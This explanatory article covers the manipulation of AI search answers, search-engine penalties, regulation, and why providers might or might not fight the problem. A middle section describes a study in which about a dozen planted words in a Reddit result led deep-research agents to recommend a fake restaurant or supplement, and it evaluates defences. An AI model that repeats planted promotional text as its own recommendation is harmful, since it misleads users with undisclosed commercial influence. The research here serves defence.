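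A site that breaks Google's policy may rank lower or disappear from the search results. The policy bans hidden text, mass-produced pages with little value, and paid links that pass ranking credit to another site. Google allows a paid link if the site tags it as sponsored, which lets Google's systems recognise the paid promotion.

Google began enforcing the policy with an update in June but had not explained how it would detect manipulation of AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Montti's (2026) *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* describes reports suggesting that another update, in August, mainly caught mass-produced AI text. By October, Google had released four spam updates in 2026. Frequent updates may be necessary because affiliate pages recovered between earlier ones.

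Penalties seem to influence companies that depend on ordinary search traffic. Several sites with many self-ranking lists lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility within weeks in early 2026, according to Search Engine Land. The losses began in blogs and guides, but Ray reports that many of these sites later lost visibility across the whole domain. Shopify, which had published more than 100 such lists, appeared to be removing many of them. Google didn't confirm that the lists caused the losses, and many of the affected sites had also published a lot of AI-written text.

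A demotion by Google may also reduce a page's value on other engines, if they use Google's results to find sources. It would then be a better deterrent than a defence inside one model. But while demotion threatens a large company's whole website, it barely affects someone with an $11 domain.

### The problem of planted comments

Penalties are even less useful when the manipulator writes on someone else's page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source AI agents that run many searches and write a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 subjects, 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, and the same few pages came up for many different questions.

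A manipulator can therefore target a whole subject by adding a comment to one of those pages, without knowing how users will phrase their questions. The researchers simulated this by changing the search results the agents received, without posting anything online. In one test, they added a 12-word recommendation for Sol Azteca, a nonexistent restaurant, to a Reddit search result about food in Austin. The agent then told the user that Sol Azteca was "highly recommended".

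With about 13 planted words on one page, the search step returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report named the planted product in 22% to 37%. These rates account for the chance of retrieval, but they still overstate a real manipulator's likely success because the researchers assumed that moderators wouldn't delete the comment and that the search engine would show it. In a separate test on a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements, the agent recommended a fake compound 10% of the time.

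Zhang and colleagues examined defences at three points:

- **Blocking sites where anyone can post.** This stops the attack, but it also removes useful advice. The average number of citations in a report fell from 14.9 to 12.9.
- **Checking pages before the agent reads them.** Software that looks for unnatural text failed because the planted comments were more fluent than real ones. A filter that discarded strange writing would have kept the advertisement and thrown out the humans.
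- **Checking the finished report.** Planted text changed so little that the manipulated report closely resembled the honest report on the same question.

The researchers conclude that none of these defences works without making the reports worse, but their evidence against blocking is weak because an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score misses much of what forums contribute. That is plausible for restaurant advice, but a provider could reasonably accept that loss for medical questions.

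They also considered asking a language model to check each page. Checking only pages from open sites would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch, so it is only a possible defence. Their tests also left out the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, because attacking those would have required publishing false claims on the live web.

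### What regulators can add

Regulators can act against sellers when demoting them in search results would do little good. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews by people who don't exist and company-run review sites that pose as independent. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. A one-in-1,000 chance of paying that would add about $50 to the expected cost of a $14 attempt. But investigators must first identify who paid for the text, and an overseas seller may ignore the fine.

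China's 2023 rules on internet advertising require a label on product reviews and similar articles that promote goods and include a way to buy them. GEO articles are written to influence an AI assistant that will recommend the product elsewhere, so they can omit the purchase link and fall outside the labeling rule, which was designed for human readers. Publicity alone did not shrink the network that Tang and colleagues studied.

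Regulation can also limit how providers penalise manipulators. Google penalises sites that rent out their reputation, such as a medical site that hosts a third party's page about the "best casinos", but not in results shown in the European Economic Area. There it may rank the rented pages separately from the rest of the site. The European Commission had opened an investigation in November 2025 into whether the policy unfairly demoted news publishers. A GEO firm that rents space on a respected site can therefore face a smaller penalty in Europe than elsewhere for the same page.

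### Do providers want to stop manipulation?

A provider that sells advertising has a reason to suppress unpaid promotion, because sellers who can get into the answer for $14 may not pay $3 to $5 per click to appear below it. In the earlier example, manipulation brought a seller 250 clicks a month. If the seller would otherwise have bought a tenth of those clicks at $4 each, the provider loses $100 a month. It loses more if bad recommendations drive users away.

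A provider also has reasons to tolerate some manipulation. Detection is expensive, and filters can remove honest pages. Manipulation can even increase demand for advertising, because an honest seller that loses its place in an answer may buy an advertisement to get its customers back. Yet Google's 2011 ranking change removed most of the advertising sites from trending results, even though most of those sites carried Google's own advertisements. Although it is a single case, this is good evidence that a provider may give up some income to protect its search engine.

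Google controls the rules of AI Mode, its conversational search service, and Search Engine Land reported in September 2026 that it was testing ordinary search advertising campaigns there. Google's own properties also receive up to about a fifth of AI Mode's citations, according to SE Ranking figures reported by Search Engine Journal. If other websites have fewer places to compete for, each place becomes more valuable and the incentive to manipulate the results grows.

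Advertisers have to identify themselves, whereas a manipulated recommendation looks like the assistant's own opinion. Wen and colleagues list this undisclosed commercial influence among the main risks of GEO. A provider could fight it for honest or selfish reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the policy alone.

Providers' financial reason to prevent manipulation is strongest where clicks are expensive, which is not necessarily where users can suffer the most harm. Because OpenAI tries to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations, a manipulated answer about a medicine may cost it no advertising revenue. If lost revenue motivates providers, manipulation should become rarer in a category after they start selling advertisements there, compared with similar categories where they don't. Researchers could check this as OpenAI expands advertising to more countries.
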